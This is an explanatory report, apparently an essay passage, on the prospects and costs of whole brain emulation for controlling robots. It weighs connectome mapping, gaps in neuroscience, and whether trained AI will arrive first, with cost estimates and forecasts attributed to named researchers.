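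Other groups are automating the same work. *Autoproof* (2025) trained a model on corrections people had made to the male fly map, and found that it could deliver 90% of the value of guided proofreading at 80% lower cost. In *ConnectomeBench2*, a single model matched human accuracy across several species at correcting splits and identifying merges. Its accuracy falls on tissue that differs from its training data, but researchers can predict where this will happen. This suggests that people could proofread a new brain more cheaply by checking only the parts where the model is likely to fail.

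### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio tries to prevent tracing errors by giving each neuron something like its own colour, which makes neurons easier to tell apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual grey images to a subway map printed in black and white, where it is hard to tell which line is which after a crossing.

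The team designed 18 proteins that fill a cell and that antibodies can tell apart, and built a separate virus to carry the gene for each one. When they inject the mixture into a mouse's brain, several viruses infect each neuron at random, and most neurons make three to six of the proteins. After the mouse dies, the team expands the tissue and washes it with antibodies in seven rounds, photographing it each time. The photographs show which of the 18 proteins each neuron contains, and that combination is the neuron's barcode.

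Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations, and in the pilot study 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell shared. Tracing software that used both barcodes and shape followed neurons eight times as far before making an error. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* also reports that the software rejoined neurons across gaps of hundreds of microns. Without such repairs, lost or damaged sections can break a map into pieces.

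The pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, about one 50,000th of a mouse brain. Payne's 2024 roadmap aimed for roughly ten times more volume and more barcodes each year, which would reach a whole mouse brain around the end of 2029. Giving each of a mouse's 70 million neurons its own combination of proteins would take at least 27 proteins, and a human brain would need 37. Because the viruses distribute the proteins at random, more would be needed in practice, although two neurons can share a barcode if their branches never come close to each other.

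More money would not remove one drawback of using barcodes in human brains. The neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so somebody would have to inject the viruses into a living person's brain. A human map would more likely depend on shape-based software such as PATHFINDER.

Another method avoids tracing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, in which each neuron carries its own RNA barcode to its synapses. Researchers then isolate the synapses and sequence the RNA to see which two barcodes meet at each one. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way and say it is much faster and cheaper than imaging. A list of connected pairs would still lack the shapes of the neurons and the sizes of the synapses, which a brain model may need.

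### From a mouse to a human

Reconstructing the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 a neuron, or roughly $5 million in all. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 a neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require lowering the cost to about one cent a neuron. The same budget for a mouse brain would allow more than $10 a neuron.

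The price of mapping a neuron fell about 165-fold between 1986 and 2024, halving roughly every five years. At that rate it would reach one cent around 2090. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to fall to about $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve nearly every year. At $1 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

Schons reaches a similar figure by a different method, multiplying the cost of a first mouse map by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map. Later maps would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. For robots, the price of the first map matters most, because a generic brain model would be enough and every robot could run a copy of it.

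That $100 billion for the map alone is more than the "tens of billions" that Schons gives for an entire human emulation. Schons based the map's cost on today's prices for microscopes and storage, whereas the emulation budget is a projection for the late 2040s. For the emulation to fit that budget, the price of a map would have to fall perhaps tenfold in about twenty years.

A fall of that size would be slower than the historical rate, which would cut the cost about fifteen-fold in twenty years. But much of the past saving came from automating human work, and Schons's $100 billion figure is already based on software doing nearly all the proofreading. Further savings would have to come from microscopes, chemistry and storage. The starting figure may also be low, because the amount of scanning depends on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, not 1,000 times.

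A rough estimate from 2026 is far lower, at about $4 billion to scan a human brain by expansion microscopy. One microscope using the best current method for tracing dense tissue scans about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Newer light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, collect data 56 times faster, which would reduce the work to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of these microscopes, which at up to $250,000 each would cost about $4 billion.

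The estimate depends heavily on the 56-fold gain in speed. The fast microscopes do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, and without them the estimate rises to more than $200 billion. It also assumes that each part of the tissue needs only one scan. E11 Bio's pilot used seven rounds of staining and imaging, which would raise the estimate from $4 billion to $28 billion if every round needed a full scan. The estimate also excludes labour, storage and proofreading. But a team that spread the scan over four years would need a quarter as many microscopes.

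Storing the data would be a problem at any of these prices. Google Research estimates that a human connectome would require as much as a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, and says this is beyond existing technologies. That is about 2,000 times the 500 petabytes Wellcome expected for the mouse, and storing the raw images at Payne's price would cost more than $2 trillion. A human project would have to discard nearly all of its raw data as it went, so it could not go back for details the software had missed.

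### Where new money is going

If money is the main limit, the forecasts depend on whether anyone provides it. Recent grants are much smaller than Schons's budgets, and most are for other purposes.

NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $19 million over five years to the University of Vermont and the University of California San Diego in September 2026. Davi Bock, whose lab took the images for the 2024 fly connectome, leads the project, which will build a shared electron microscopy observatory. Its pilot projects include studies of single-celled organisms and the eyes of sharks and other animals. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock plans to run many smaller projects for researchers who lack the equipment rather than look for another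 "Mount Everest" connectome. The observatory may improve the methods for mapping connectomes, but it will not try to map a whole mouse brain.

A more ambitious project began in November. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such non-invasive recordings lack the detail that emulation needs, so the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however well it predicted the scans.

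The main public programme aimed at a mouse map, which the US National Institutes of Health started in 2023, has a slower schedule than Schons's. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome's study set a goal of 2033 to 2038. E11 Bio's target is at least three years earlier than either. The Stanford project shows that private donors will fund large brain models, but its donors chose a model built from scans of living people, which will produce results sooner than a wiring map would.

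### Funding and breakthroughs

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that even the small-animal model needs more and better data, and that getting the data depends on some key technological breakthroughs as well as funding. Schons thinks these breakthroughs are nearly achieved for insects and fish larvae. Software is taking over the proofreading, and microscopes are recording wider areas of the brain.

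Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible in the near term, so a working model of a mouse brain depends on the unsolved problem of inferring how neurons behave from their structure. A funder can be fairly sure that $1 billion would buy a wiring map of a mouse brain, because the methods already work on small pieces of it. But Schons's $1 billion for a working model also has to cover solving the inference problem.

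## The view that unsolved neuroscience is the main limit

A complete map of a human brain would not be enough to simulate it on a computer, because nobody can yet get from the map most of the numbers that a brain model's equations need. On this view, the timeline for a brain model that could control a robot depends more on closing that gap than on the price of mapping.

The usual evidence for this view is the failure to emulate the worm. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student building digital models of small nervous systems, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. The failure doesn't quite prove this, because the recordings of the worm's activity are also poor. But Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) also call wiring maps necessary but not sufficient, even though they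 argue in *Connectomes* that such maps are becoming central to neuroscience.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A synapse seen in an electron microscope image may respond strongly, weakly or not at all. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) report in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that a synapse's size and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial part of its strength, but only for some classes of synapse.

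Much of the rest depends on molecules. Receptors, the proteins that respond to the chemical a neuron releases, determine the size and speed of the response. Ion channels, pores in the neuron's membrane, determine how easily it fires. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can spread well beyond one synapse and change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same circuit may behave differently in a hungry animal and a fed one.

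The worm shows how much this can matter. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated its neurons with light while filming the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry some of the signals sent outside synapses, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

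Labelling molecules in preserved tissue would fill in some of what is missing, but not all of it.

| Missing from the map | What it does | What a labelled scan of dead tissue could show |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse strength | Sets how much one neuron affects the next | Part of it, from size and molecules |
| Receptors and ion channels | Set the size and speed of responses | Types and rough numbers, but not how well they work |
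| Neuromodulators | Change how groups of neurons respond | Which neurons could respond, but not the level at any moment |
| Glia (cells other than neurons) | Regulate synapses and support neurons | Shape and position, but not activity |
| Rules of plasticity | Determine how synapses change with experience | Indirect clues at most |

Cells switch many proteins on and off by attaching small chemical tags to them. Kording and colleagues think it likely that some details of this tagging disappear after death or cannot be detected with today's antibodies. If a model needed those details, spending more on scanning would not help.

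Nobody knows which of these details a brain model needs. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. A funder therefore can't yet write a specification for the scan.

### Why recordings do not settle the numbers

Researchers could instead fit the numbers to recordings, but many different models can match the same recording.

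Suppose neuron C receives input from neuron A, which excites it, and neuron B, which inhibits it. C's firing rate is *C = aA − bB*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two synapses. One model has weak synapses, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and another has strong synapses, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5. In the living animal, A and B fire at the same rate because the same source drives both.

| Situation | A (spikes per second) | B | C with weak synapses | C with strong synapses |
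|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded while the animal rests | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Recorded while it moves | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Experimenter silences B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Both models fit the recordings perfectly. When A and B fire together, C fires at (*a* − *b*) times their rate, so we can learn from the recordings only that *a* − *b* is 0.5. A thousand more hours of the same recording would not change that. Silencing B would show which model is right, because C would then fire at either 10 or 20 spikes a second.

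Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in 2004 that very different circuit parameters can also produce similar network activity in realistic models. A mammalian neuron receives thousands of inputs, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity than a neuron with two inputs.

A wiring map reduces the ambiguity by ruling out every connection that does not exist, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity entirely. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) describe realistic networks of spiking neurons as "necessarily underconstrained" even with the best available data on connectivity. They required the whole network to be active in a plausible way, and used that requirement to find the connections that mattered most.

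Some results are more hopeful. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, theoretical work has shown that one wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can settle which one is right. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) predicted the activity of neurons in the fly's visual system from the wiring plus an assumption about what the circuit is for (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). That system is unusually favourable, however, because it repeats the same columns, so its neurons fall into a few hundred types that can share the same parameters. Kording and colleagues add that a model fitted to one task may need refitting for another.

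If two models produce the same activity, a robot could use either in situations the recordings covered. Kording and colleagues don't ask for exact values, only for values whose predictions hold up. But a robot would constantly meet situations the recordings had not covered, starting with the control of an unfamiliar body. The two models in the example would give different commands as soon as A and B stopped firing together.

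Experimenters can break the tie by activating or silencing neurons, as in the example, but this becomes slow in larger brains. Stimulating each of a fly's 140,000 neurons once, at a minute each, would take about three months of nonstop work. A mouse's 70 million neurons would take 133 years. Teams could divide the work among many animals. If they knew that neurons of the same type behave alike, they could also test just one of each type. But they would still have to record activity in the rest of the brain during each test, which nobody can do in a mouse.

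### How little of a brain anyone can record

The best worm recordings capture about half the neurons and last only a few minutes. Larval zebrafish recordings cover up to about 80% of the brain. Researchers make both by filming glowing neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this method usually takes only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many neurons.

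For larger brains, Schons compares how many samples researchers can record each second with how many they would need. They can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times per second, or 20 million samples a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times per second, fast enough to follow most spikes, would take 14 billion samples a second, about 700 times the current rate. Recording a human brain that often would take about 17 trillion samples a second, about 860,000 times the current rate.

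In the 1980s, researchers could sample about five neurons 200 times per second, or 1,000 samples per second. That rate has grown about 20,000-fold in forty years, doubling roughly every three years. If that continued, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in a little under thirty years and a human brain in about fifty-five. Kording and colleagues put the doubling time for electrical recordings alone at about seven years. At that pace, the mouse would take about 65 years and the human nearly 140.

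Both calculations leave out physical obstacles that will probably get in the way. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot image deep into it, and stronger lasers heat and damage the cells. Electrodes reach deeper but injure the tissue they pass through. Using the optical method in people would require genetically altering neurons in a living brain, as protein barcodes would. Money alone is unlikely to solve these problems.

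### Plasticity

Learning is the hardest part to model. Synapses change on several timescales at once. Some strengthen or weaken for less than a second after a burst of activity. Others change over minutes or hours and stay changed. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Researchers know much less about the slow changes than about the fast ones.

Neuroscientists do have simple rules for how synapses change. In one, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakens if it fires just after. But the simplest version does not reproduce what happens when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts. More elaborate versions mostly come from laboratory experiments with artificial patterns of stimulation, and it is unknown whether they hold during normal brain activity.

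Researchers can't watch synapses in full detail in a living brain as it learns. Microscopes can follow the small bumps on which many synapses sit, near the surface of a living mouse's brain, for weeks, but they can't show the molecules inside. Electron and expansion microscopy do show synapses in full detail, but they work on dead tissue, so a team can't scan the same synapse again a day later, whatever its budget.

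Most brain models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, leave long-term plasticity out of their computing estimates and acknowledge that emulations without it could not form new memories. With fixed synapses, a robot's brain model would also be unable to adapt to its new body.

Errors in the rules of plasticity are also worse than errors in fixed synapses, because they build up. If a rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% every hour, the synapse would be 2.7 times too strong after a hundred hours. Real brains have ways of keeping their synapses in balance, and a model would have to include them. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, give some idea of how sensitive the machinery is, because they interfere with forming new memories while leaving people able to walk and talk.

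### The price of finding the rules

A rough estimate from 2026 gives the cost of measuring these rules in a dish. For each measurement, a laboratory would grow neurons of a known type from stem cells, stimulate them in a set way, wait for a set time, preserve them, and examine their molecules under a microscope. Preserving the neurons kills them, so following a change through ten moments would take ten separate batches.

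| Measurements | Microscopes, for one year's work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. For example, 500 types of neuron, 20 patterns of stimulation, 10 chemical conditions and 10 moments in time make 1 million combinations. If the result also depended on which of 100 kinds of neighbour a neuron was connected to, there would be 100 million. Nobody has established whether it does, and the answer could make the difference between a $100 million project and one costing up to $10 billion.

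The strongest reason to doubt that this approach will work is that neurons in a dish lack the body, hormones and natural activity of a brain, so they may follow different rules from neurons in a brain. If they do, more measurements in a dish would not show how a brain works. Cost is a weaker objection, because even $10 billion would fit within the tens of billions that Schons allows for a human emulation.

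Money also can't shorten some of the waiting. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and a change that unfolds over three months takes three months to observe. Simulating individual synapses molecule by molecule would avoid the wait and show every moment instead of one. But at today's prices, each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with under about $100 for a real one.

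### Where memories are stored

A robot's brain model would not need anyone's memories, but it would have to form new ones, so its builders need to know what changes physically when a brain learns. A prominent 2016 review claimed "a clear consensus" that memories lie in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim in their survey, and about 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, rather than finer molecular detail.

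That is a clear majority, but respondents agreed less when the questions became more specific. The researchers asked whether someone with perfect techniques could read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included every molecule. Only 45.6% thought so, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this to genetics, where biologists know exactly which units of DNA carry the code for a protein, while neuroscientists have no agreed equivalent for memory.

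The same neuroscientists gave emulation from a preserved brain a median probability of 40%. Their median for reading at least some memories from a preserved brain was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median reflects few respondents' views. Self-described memory experts were not clearly more or less confident than the others. More expertise doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement, as one would expect if no one has yet done the experiments that would settle it.

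The case that memories are stored in the brain's structure is still fairly good. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories, so those memories cannot depend on continuous activity. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but considered the evidence inconclusive. For a robot, the disagreement about mechanism matters more than the 40%, because an engineer who doesn't know how the brain stores memories can't be sure that a model will form new ones.

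### What money could test

People who see money as the limit reply that researchers can answer the open questions if they get enough funding, starting with small animals, as in Schons's $100 million proposal for a fly or a larval zebrafish.

Kording and colleagues propose carrying the results over to larger brains by training an AI system to translate a labelled image of a synapse or neuron into the numbers a model needs, with a measure of how uncertain each number is. They call it a compiler, after the programs that turn code into instructions a machine can run. Training it would take matched examples, in which a laboratory measures how a piece of tissue responds to drugs, light or other interventions and then scans the same tissue.

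The compiler's advantage is that it would learn from parts rather than whole brains. Once it had seen enough examples of each kind of synapse, it could fill in the numbers for a brain that nobody had recorded. Kording and colleagues think this would take matched measurements for hundreds of classes of synapse, under several conditions each, and that automated equipment is approaching the necessary speed. No such dataset exists yet, and they say the shortage is of data, "not ideas". Several of the 25 co-authors, including Payne, Shiu and Deng, work on mapping or emulating brains, so they would benefit from funding to collect it.

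If they are right, much of the apparent scientific obstacle is a large, tedious measuring job. Their appendix lists reasons for doubt. Structure may predict behaviour well only in very regular circuits, and not in the variable cortex of mammals. A compiler trained on one species may fail on another. Small errors in each synapse may add up across a whole brain, although artificial neural networks tolerate such errors surprisingly well.

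Kording and colleagues would first test the compiler on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. Its input is light, its output is spikes, and biologists already know its cell types well. If the compiler could not produce a working model of the retina, Kording and colleagues write, the programme would have failed. In the worm, they would test whether adding molecular labels improves predictions over wiring alone.

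The most informative result would be how predictions improve as the data grow. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks that could predict the neurons' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.6. If that trend held, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, which a funder could pay for. These networks are simulations, not emulations, but the same measure would work for either.

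It would be evidence that money cannot solve the problem if the model's error stopped falling while still well above the natural variation between trials, and adding more animals, labels and interventions did not reduce it. The strongest evidence would come from learning. Worms become more attracted to a smell they have encountered with food, and a model given the same experience should change its preference by the same amount. If it kept failing even after researchers had matched recordings and scans from many trained and untrained worms, they would be missing something they did not know how to measure.

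Such a failure would be hard to interpret at first, because the cause could be a missing measurement, a poor model or too little detail. A success would also not show that the same approach would work for humans. Most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so the zebrafish and the fly are better guides to the human brain, but neither learns anything as complicated as controlling a humanoid body.

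## The view that trained AI will come first

A robot does not need a simulated human brain to cook, clean or carry boxes if engineers can train a neural network to do the same work. Today's humanoid robots already run on trained policies. If those policies become good enough, people could buy capable robots without waiting for a human connectome or a theory of plasticity, and robots with simulated brains would have to compete with them.

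Schons compares language models to aircraft, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of copying a bird's feathers and muscles. Schons is explaining why such models are not brain simulators, but the comparison also supports the case for trained AI, since engineers achieved useful flight without copying birds. A trained policy also learns on the robot body it will control, or on a virtual copy of it, while a brain model would start with skills tuned to a human body and have to relearn them for the robot's.

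### Hanson's case for the opposite order

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulation would come first. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), engineers learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. The emulations, or "ems", then become cheap enough to take over almost all human jobs.

Hanson's main reason is that copying can be easier than understanding. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares the brain to an old computer program. A programmer who wants to run it on a new machine can guess how it works and write a new version, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one. The emulator will run the program even if the programmer never understands it. Emulating a brain would take cheap computers, detailed enough scans, and a model of how every kind of brain cell processes signals.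 Hanson expected all three within roughly a century. The analogy is weakest on the cell models, because emulator programmers usually have documentation for the old computer, and no such documentation exists for neurons.

Hanson also thought that AI was improving slowly, and estimated in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. But an economy of ems might double every month instead of every fifteen years, which would speed up AI research. So even in Hanson's scenario, trained AI might follow emulation within a year or two, although fast-running ems could experience many centuries in between.

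Since then Hanson's dates for AI have moved closer. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. By Shapira's account in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson said it could take a hundred years and agreed that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. An episode of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, has a chapter on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. Hanson still presents the book's scenario, most recently in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk in Puerto Rico. But he also estimated roughly a century for emulation, so unless that estimate has changed too, it is no longer clear from his figures that emulation would come first.

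Hanson and Shapira disagree mostly about how to measure progress. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, which changes slowly, while Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can handle and how well. Hanson's measure is arguably better for a working robot, but it doesn't strengthen the case for emulation much, because regulation, the need to reorganise work and other obstacles to adopting AI would also slow companies in adopting emulated workers.

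### The odds that emulation comes first

In October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 people on Metaculus was a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Metaculus forecasters also put a 1% chance on mind uploading happening before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. The two questions are nearly the same and were answered by the same community, so the second forecast adds little support to the first.

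Sandberg's model uses a different method but leads to a similar conclusion. Only about 2% of all its runs reached emulation before 2040, so emulation is very unlikely to come first if AGI arrives by then.

Recent forecasts for AI are much earlier than 2040. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An automated coder is not AGI, but even if it arrived ten years later than forecast, it would still come before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

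### What an emulated worker would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest recent argument that emulation will come too late to compete with trained AI. Its estimates are rough, and djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing. Claude wrote the appendices, which contain most of the detailed figures.

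djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and broadly accepts Schons's dates for emulation. djbinder adds that even the emulation Schons has in mind seems to be a generic brain with fixed synapses.

Even if emulation arrived in time, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, with a central estimate of $40,000, and could run at up to about five times human speed. djbinder draws several comparisons from these figures.

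| Comparison | Emulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of skilled human thought | $8,000–40,000 | About $200 for a senior knowledge worker |
| Writing a 2,000-word memo | Several hours at $40,000 an hour | A few cents for a leading AI model |
| Use of the same computer chips | One emulation | 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model |

A robot's work would cost more than the first row suggests. The $8,000 figure assumes that the emulation runs at five times human speed, which helps with writing memos but not with carrying a tray. A robot's brain model has to run in real time, so an hour of its work would cost the full $40,000, or 200 times a highly paid person's hourly wage.

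Cheaper computing would shrink that gap. If computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, as Eliasmith assumes in his timeline, the cost of emulation would fall 200-fold in about eleven and a half years. But cheaper computing would also make trained AI cheaper, so emulation could eventually undercut human wages and still be a worse choice than AI.

Hanson would dispute this. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues that machines have an advantage over human minds largely because computer hardware improves quickly while brains do not. Artificial software loses that advantage once a brain's "software" runs on computers too. In reply, djbinder argues that the brain's design is a poor fit for a computer. Evolution worked under tight physical limits, and much of the brain does things that have no bearing on abstract thought, so a faithful copy would waste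 computing power. Here djbinder's argument seems stronger, because equal access to hardware would help emulations only if they used it about as efficiently as trained AI does, and a model that updates hundreds of trillions of synapses probably would not.

Emulations might become much more efficient through distillation, training a smaller neural network to copy a larger system's outputs. According to djbinder, Carlsmith's (2020) estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work is about a thousand times lower than the amount needed for a detailed biological model. The network might copy the next few seconds of an emulation's behaviour with fairly little computing, but djbinder doubts that it could follow how a person's memories and beliefs change over months. Generating the training data might also mean running an emulated person through years of experience, which would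 be a serious moral problem.

Distillation also removes what made the machine distinctive. The smaller network would be a simulation, and inside a robot it would be another trained policy, though one trained to imitate an emulated brain.

### Funding that arrives too late

Hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI, while djbinder guesses that work specifically on emulation gets tens of millions a year at most. djbinder concedes that spending on AI's scale would bring emulation forward substantially, but considers such spending unlikely before AGI. After AGI, investors could have the money and the tools for emulation, but trained AI would already be doing the work that might have earned back their investment.

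A smaller increase might not help much. An extra $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending, but new laboratories take years to build and staff. djbinder expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. If it is ten years away, djbinder guesses that all the field's work by then, costing about $600 million in total, would save AGI only about two months of work. Early spending could also be wasted if a mouse connectome left out a molecule that turned out to matter.

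These are guesses about when AGI will come and what funders will do. If AGI takes fifty years, Schons's case for spending now is largely unaffected, because the small-animal experiments would have decades to produce results.

Emulations could also come first if governments halted AI development for long enough. djbinder gives a 10% chance that international politics would allow a halt, assuming emulations would be useful enough to justify one. A halt might slow emulation as well, unless the rules exempted the AI tools that trace neurons.

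### Whether AI would shorten the wait

If AGI comes first, it could help build the brain model. AI is already taking over neuron tracing and proofreading, and djbinder expects both to become almost free after AGI. AI could also choose which experiments to run, fit the equations to recordings, and write faster simulation software.

AI might help most with simulation. Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule now costs far more than measuring one in a dish, but AI could reduce both the number of simulations needed and the cost of each. It could also reduce the number of laboratory experiments needed, but not the cost of each, because the neurons would still have to grow.

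Even with AGI, djbinder counts three stages that have to happen mostly one after another.

| Stage | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, running the model and checking its behaviour, probably more than once |
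| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue |
| Total | 7–20 months | |

The post's overall estimate is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than a year. More intelligence would not shorten it much, as expansion microscopy illustrates. Technicians would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would need four to five days, mostly for gels to set and stains to soak in. Robots could process more blocks at once, but each would take as long as before.

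The schedule also depends on equipment that does not exist yet. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 fast microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan would need. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year. According to djbinder, the fast microscopes are simple enough for a factory to produce in bulk, and production could start while the neurons were growing, but the factory would have to build them at more than a hundred times the current rate.

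A year looks more like a minimum than a central estimate, because it allows for few failures. If each stage had a 50% chance of working on any attempt, each would need two attempts on average, and the expected total would be 14 to 40 months. It would be longer if a failure in the mouse sent researchers back to growing neurons. Researchers might also want to test the method on monkeys before scanning a person. If neurons in a dish follow different rules from neurons in a brain, the first stage could fail no matter how many batches the laboratory grew.

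Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply along the whole chain of steps. Chemistry sets the pace of many steps, some of the knowledge comes only from years of hands-on training, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to settle. The economist Luis Garicano described the general problem to Mounk in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still have to go through years of clinical trials, and these "weak links" hold back the whole process.

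The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project speeds up by a factor of *1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two current figures for *s*, both from AI development. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April 2026 survey that AI made their coding about four times as fast. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the gain for all AI research labour at 1.7 times. The table applies both figures to a 22-year programme, roughly the time from now to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The fractions of work that AI can speed up are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

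| Speed-up on the work AI can help with | If that is half the work | If that is four-fifths of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 17 years | 15 years |
| 4 times | 14 years | 9 years |
| Unlimited | 11 years | 4 years |

Schons's date probably allows for some help from AI already, so the savings would be smaller. The speed-up figures also come from people who write software, not people who stain brain tissue, and the survey's respondents may overestimate their own gains. As AI improves, though, the relevant figures shift from today's toward those in the last row, where the time left depends entirely on how much of the work is waiting for chemical and biological processes.

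Adding more AI researchers might also bring smaller gains than expected. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argued against the idea that millions of ems could finish AI research almost instantly. In some fields where economists have measured it, progress grows with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make about ten times the progress. The same reasoning applies to AI systems studying brains.

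How much AI can do in research depends a good deal on how quickly someone can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can now often complete very large software tasks when the answers are easy to check. Neuron tracing is easy to check because researchers can compare the result with neurons that people have already proofread. Model fitting is also easy to check, because researchers can hold back some recordings and see whether the model predicts them. Choosing which molecules to label is slower to check, because the only real test is to scan a brain, build the model and see whether it works, which takes months.

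Open-ended research involves many choices of the second kind. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University says that AI is getting better at AI research very rapidly, but argues that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. That fits Schons's view that, for the next several years, AI will remove one obstacle after another while laboratory work sets the schedule. The estimate of about a year applies later, once AGI is working and someone is willing to spend around $10 billion on equipment. Both could be right, in which case the brain model would arrive a few years after AGI, if anyone still wanted one.

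### Who would still want one

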